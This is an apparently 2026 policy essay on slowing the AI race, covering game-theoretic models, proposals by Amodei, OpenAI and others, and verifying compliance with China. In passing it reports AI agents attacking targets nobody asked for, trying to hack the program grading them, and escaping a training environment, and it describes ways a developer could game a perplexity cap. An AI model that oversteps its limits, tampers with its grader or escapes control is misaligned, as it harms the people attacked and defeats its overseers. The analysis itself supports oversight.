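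Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. If a firm can race in secret for L months before its rival notices, it gains a lead of (1 − g) × L. When g is 0.5, six hidden months give it a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Disclosure laws could therefore help slow a race even though they cost little, but only if information about what a developer has reaches its rivals or someone they trust. Confidential reports to a California regulator do not reach the Chinese government.

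In Armstrong's model, knowledge makes a race more dangerous because teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh reach a seemingly contradictory result because the firms in their model keep watching their rivals and can punish one that breaks away.

In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and it may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is too low, both race until disaster is certain. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

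For two countries, Gan works out how much monitoring a joint pause needs. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. If the other side discovers a cheat with probability p in time to respond, cheating stops paying when

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5

which gives p of about 32 percent. Inspectors don't need to catch every violation, but the time they have keeps shrinking. Compute goes on growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader, while one that cheats after two years needs fewer than six. Catching cheats faster costs more, and in the example neither country finds the pause worth its cost after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement.

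A pause is also harder to sustain when the countries are more alike. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months. No voluntary pause would then hold at the baseline cost of monitoring. Chip exports that bring China's compute closer to America's would therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

### What changes when the inputs change

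Gan takes the 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent risk and the follower's lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lengthens the takeoff period to about 48 months, but it lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75 percent to 4 percent. In all these cases, competing labs go faster than they would jointly choose.

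The share of the hurry that comes from the prize is less certain, because it depends on the assumed risk and on which of the two forces is removed first. At a 75 percent risk, removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the other force closes only 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. At a 25 percent risk, the average falls to 44 percent. Below a risk of about 12 percent, no value of the prize reproduces the assumed race.

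Gan reports the effect of one lab's restraint only for the 75 percent case, so the 27 percent figure is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Restraint by one developer achieves little when several equal rivals are unrestrained, but much more when that developer is well ahead and slows only briefly. The success of the leader's solo pause also depends on the follower no longer being dangerous after the leader has finished. If the follower is still dangerous then, the risk rises from 29 percent to 94 percent.

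All of Gan's results in favour of delay also depend on safety researchers learning something useful during the delay. If they learn nothing, slowing down only prolongs the exposure to dangerous models, so racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

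## Proposals for limits that bind all leading developers

Gan estimates that a limit on one of three equal labs achieves less than a third as much as the same limit on all three. From July to December 2026, AI company employees, two rival laboratories and the British prime minister proposed ways to bind more developers at once. Most wanted some form of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

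In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They were not yet asking for a slowdown itself.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of models. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same flaws could take over the whole internet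 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models give them plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order:

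1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
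3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with evaluators, which doesn't slow a company down much. The second step would be a far greater burden on Anthropic, and it depends on competitors and the government. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like an agreement of that kind.

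The evaluators could still matter a great deal for the later steps, because people who work inside a lab every day are more likely to notice a secret project than officials who read the lab's reports.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. The last two principles would restrict development itself, which no AI law in force does.

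Amodei still rejects a complete pause because he considers it infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project says Amodei's proposal falls well short. He objects that Amodei seems to expect the right choices at home to make the risks very small, with little help from abroad. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

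The proposals differ mainly on how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the United States might get most of that time by using up its lead over China, but a decade of research would require an agreement with China.

### Starting with American developers

In August the AI Futures Project suggested that strict domestic rules come before an international agreement, reversing the order in a scenario it had published earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. They call their proposals tentative and say they spent about a week on them.

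By November the group had a more concrete plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then limit the share of computing power used to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 percent for such research and 19 percent for serving customers. Under a cap of about 20 percent, the share for customers rises to 51 percent, and the share for other research, including safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

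Such a cap would hurt a company less than switching off its chips, because it could sell much of the freed compute to customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Gan's formula gives about nine months for a cut from 64 to 15 percent. The two estimates aren't independent, since Gan took the length of the takeoff period from the AI Futures Project. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster and should be used to build a more durable system.

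### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei says it also encourages something like embedded evaluators across the industry.

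The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reports that the signatories regard it as "morally binding", which in practice means a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much compute to use for research and gains as much as before from getting ahead. But the audits could lower the risk by making labs work harder on safety.

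Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the White House accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The White House never meant it to slow the race. The case for this approach is that it covers the leading American developers at once, without waiting for Congress or giving ground to China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the signing that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. The administration was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, audits that impose little burden today could later be used to enforce a limit.

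### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

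Altman and Brockman apply the falling-behind argument to companies, saying that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious labs from being left behind. As an example, they say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

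For a yardstick they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). To calculate it, researchers give the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that the model assigns to each word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and

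perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower loss or perplexity means a better model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss alone.

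His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it learns through rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

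In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict developers more today.

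Kaplan also argues that developers could easily raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word with a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. A subtler cheat would give those words a tiny probability instead. If one word in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each such word a probability of e^−200, its loss rises by about 0.2. A perplexity of 4 becomes 4.9, and the model is about as useful as before. Auditors would probably catch this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch better ones.

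Finally, Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan wants developers to also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

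Larsen and colleagues share many of these doubts but would still welcome the limit if a neutral third party judged compliance. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and that capabilities could then jump if a developer broke the limit or a spy stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on training methods, although compliance with that restriction is much harder to check than a score.

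I think a perplexity limit is worth having as one of several measures. On its own, it would miss the kind of training that produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

### The Manchester Compact

On the day Altman and Brockman published their essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

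The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover every country that has a leading developer. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. The compact's four subjects also don't include a limit on speed. Incident disclosure is the most promising of the four, because governments can agree to it without giving up any of their lead.

### Slowing down within the lead

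An agreement among democracies would leave out China. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), Elliot Leavy objects that slowing down would help China, and he sides with Trump on the need to win.

Amodei replies that democracies can slow down without losing their lead if they hold on to their export controls. Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead and halve their speed. The time until China draws level is

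lead ÷ (China's speed − American speed)

with full speed counted as 1. If China keeps to full speed, it catches up after 16 months. The Americans have made eight months' worth of progress by then, so they have gained a delay of eight months, exactly as long as their lead.

| China's speed while American developers go at half speed | China catches up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 125% | 11 months | 5 months |
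| 100% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 83% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 67% | 48 months | 24 months |

The slowdown would have to reduce China's speed by between a sixth and a third to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. That is possible if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and chips, as Lifland and colleagues believe. The top row shows what could happen if the controls failed and China acquired many more chips. Leavy's objection is right only about a slowdown that outlasts the lead.

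*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than its lead in months. As AI takes over more research, compute increasingly replaces people. The country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI workers into its economy or, if necessary, its military. If this is right, the United States could lose its lead in models and still regain it quickly.

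Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. If four American companies each had a quarter of the American total and China put all its chips into one project, each company's advantage would fall from nine-fold to 2.25-fold. A large relaxation of export controls could erase the remaining advantage.

### The hotline and what a deal with China would need

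The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little so far. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an escaped model attacked computers in the other country. But neither side could use it to find out how capable the other's unreleased models are, so it can't support a mutual slowdown.

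Trump doesn't seem to want to go much further, and his opposition to robust regulation is hard to reconcile with a binding limit on the speed of AI development. China hasn't proposed such a limit either, and even the Qiushi essay that warned of human extinction didn't include one.

If they changed their minds, each side would have to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are doing. The largest training runs are hard to hide. Suppose that a developer wants to spend 10^26 FLOP on one model in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

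10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site with roughly 29,000 chips needs 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Satellite pictures and electricity records can reveal a site of that size, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

That requires someone to go inside or install monitoring equipment that both governments trust. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would work for American companies, but China would be unlikely to accept an auditor chosen by the US government. American companies would be just as reluctant to let in inspectors who might pass their methods to Chinese rivals. Smaller experiments are even harder to police, because a developer can find a better algorithm using far fewer chips and use it once the agreement ends.

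Imperfect inspections could still reach the 32 percent chance of detection that deters cheating in Gan's example. Four inspections with a 10 percent chance each, independent of one another, would give

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34 percent

But all four inspections would have to take place before the cheater gained a decisive lead. At one per quarter, they would take a year, which is longer than the lead that CAISI measured.

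### Who sets the limits, and whether the race is real

The media scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A common limit tends to preserve the developers' current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead.

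Amodei can reply that he asked governments to require embedded evaluators from every frontier developer, and that his second essay outlines a law. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the first essay, though Karpf thinks OpenAI is losing to Anthropic. These are fair answers about legislation, but they don't defend the White House accord or a voluntary perplexity limit, where the companies would largely judge themselves.

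Bauschard objects to the race itself. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet also treats American control of it as the way to keep China from dominating the world. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. He also asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

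Amodei's best answer is that pacing addresses the danger of losing control of AI, whoever is ahead. Bauschard's criticism may even help the case for pacing. If a lead in models is less decisive than Amodei says, the United States gives up less by slowing down. The criticism does more to weaken the case for export controls, which could make China race harder. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

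In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't endorse, and supporters promise benefits that might never come. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, perhaps after more incidents, and fears that they will choose a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one.

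### What regional laws can contribute

Some of the preparation already exists in regional law. The table compares Amodei's five principles with the nearest binding rules in Europe and the American states:

| Amodei's principle | Nearest regional rule |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Required by the EU, California and, from 2027 or 2028, New York and Illinois |
| Testing and auditing | The EU requires testing; Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 |
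| Embedded evaluators | None, though the EU's AI Office can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| Speed limits on recursive self-improvement | None |
| Pacing the frontier | None |

Legislators who want the first two can start from wording that developers already follow. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company has supported state transparency laws but thinks transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides state rules unless that law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

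Regional regulators could also act as the referee that Altman and Brockman's proposal lacks. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral organisation could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing the perplexity of different companies' models. The EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute could run that comparison. Neither has enough access today to enforce a limit on unreleased models, because the EU's powers mainly concern models on its market and the British institute relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

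Existing laws could also get in the way of a single agreement. They set different compute thresholds and deadlines for reporting incidents. Governments would have to reconcile such differences, and regulators might resist giving up their own procedures. Trade disputes are a bigger obstacle. American officials who regard EU digital rules as a barrier to American companies are unlikely to let the EU inspect American laboratories.

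An international agreement binds governments, and each government needs its own law to bind its companies. The EU and the three American states already have most of the rules they would need for reporting and testing. None of them limits how fast a developer may advance, so they would have no conflicting limits to repeal.
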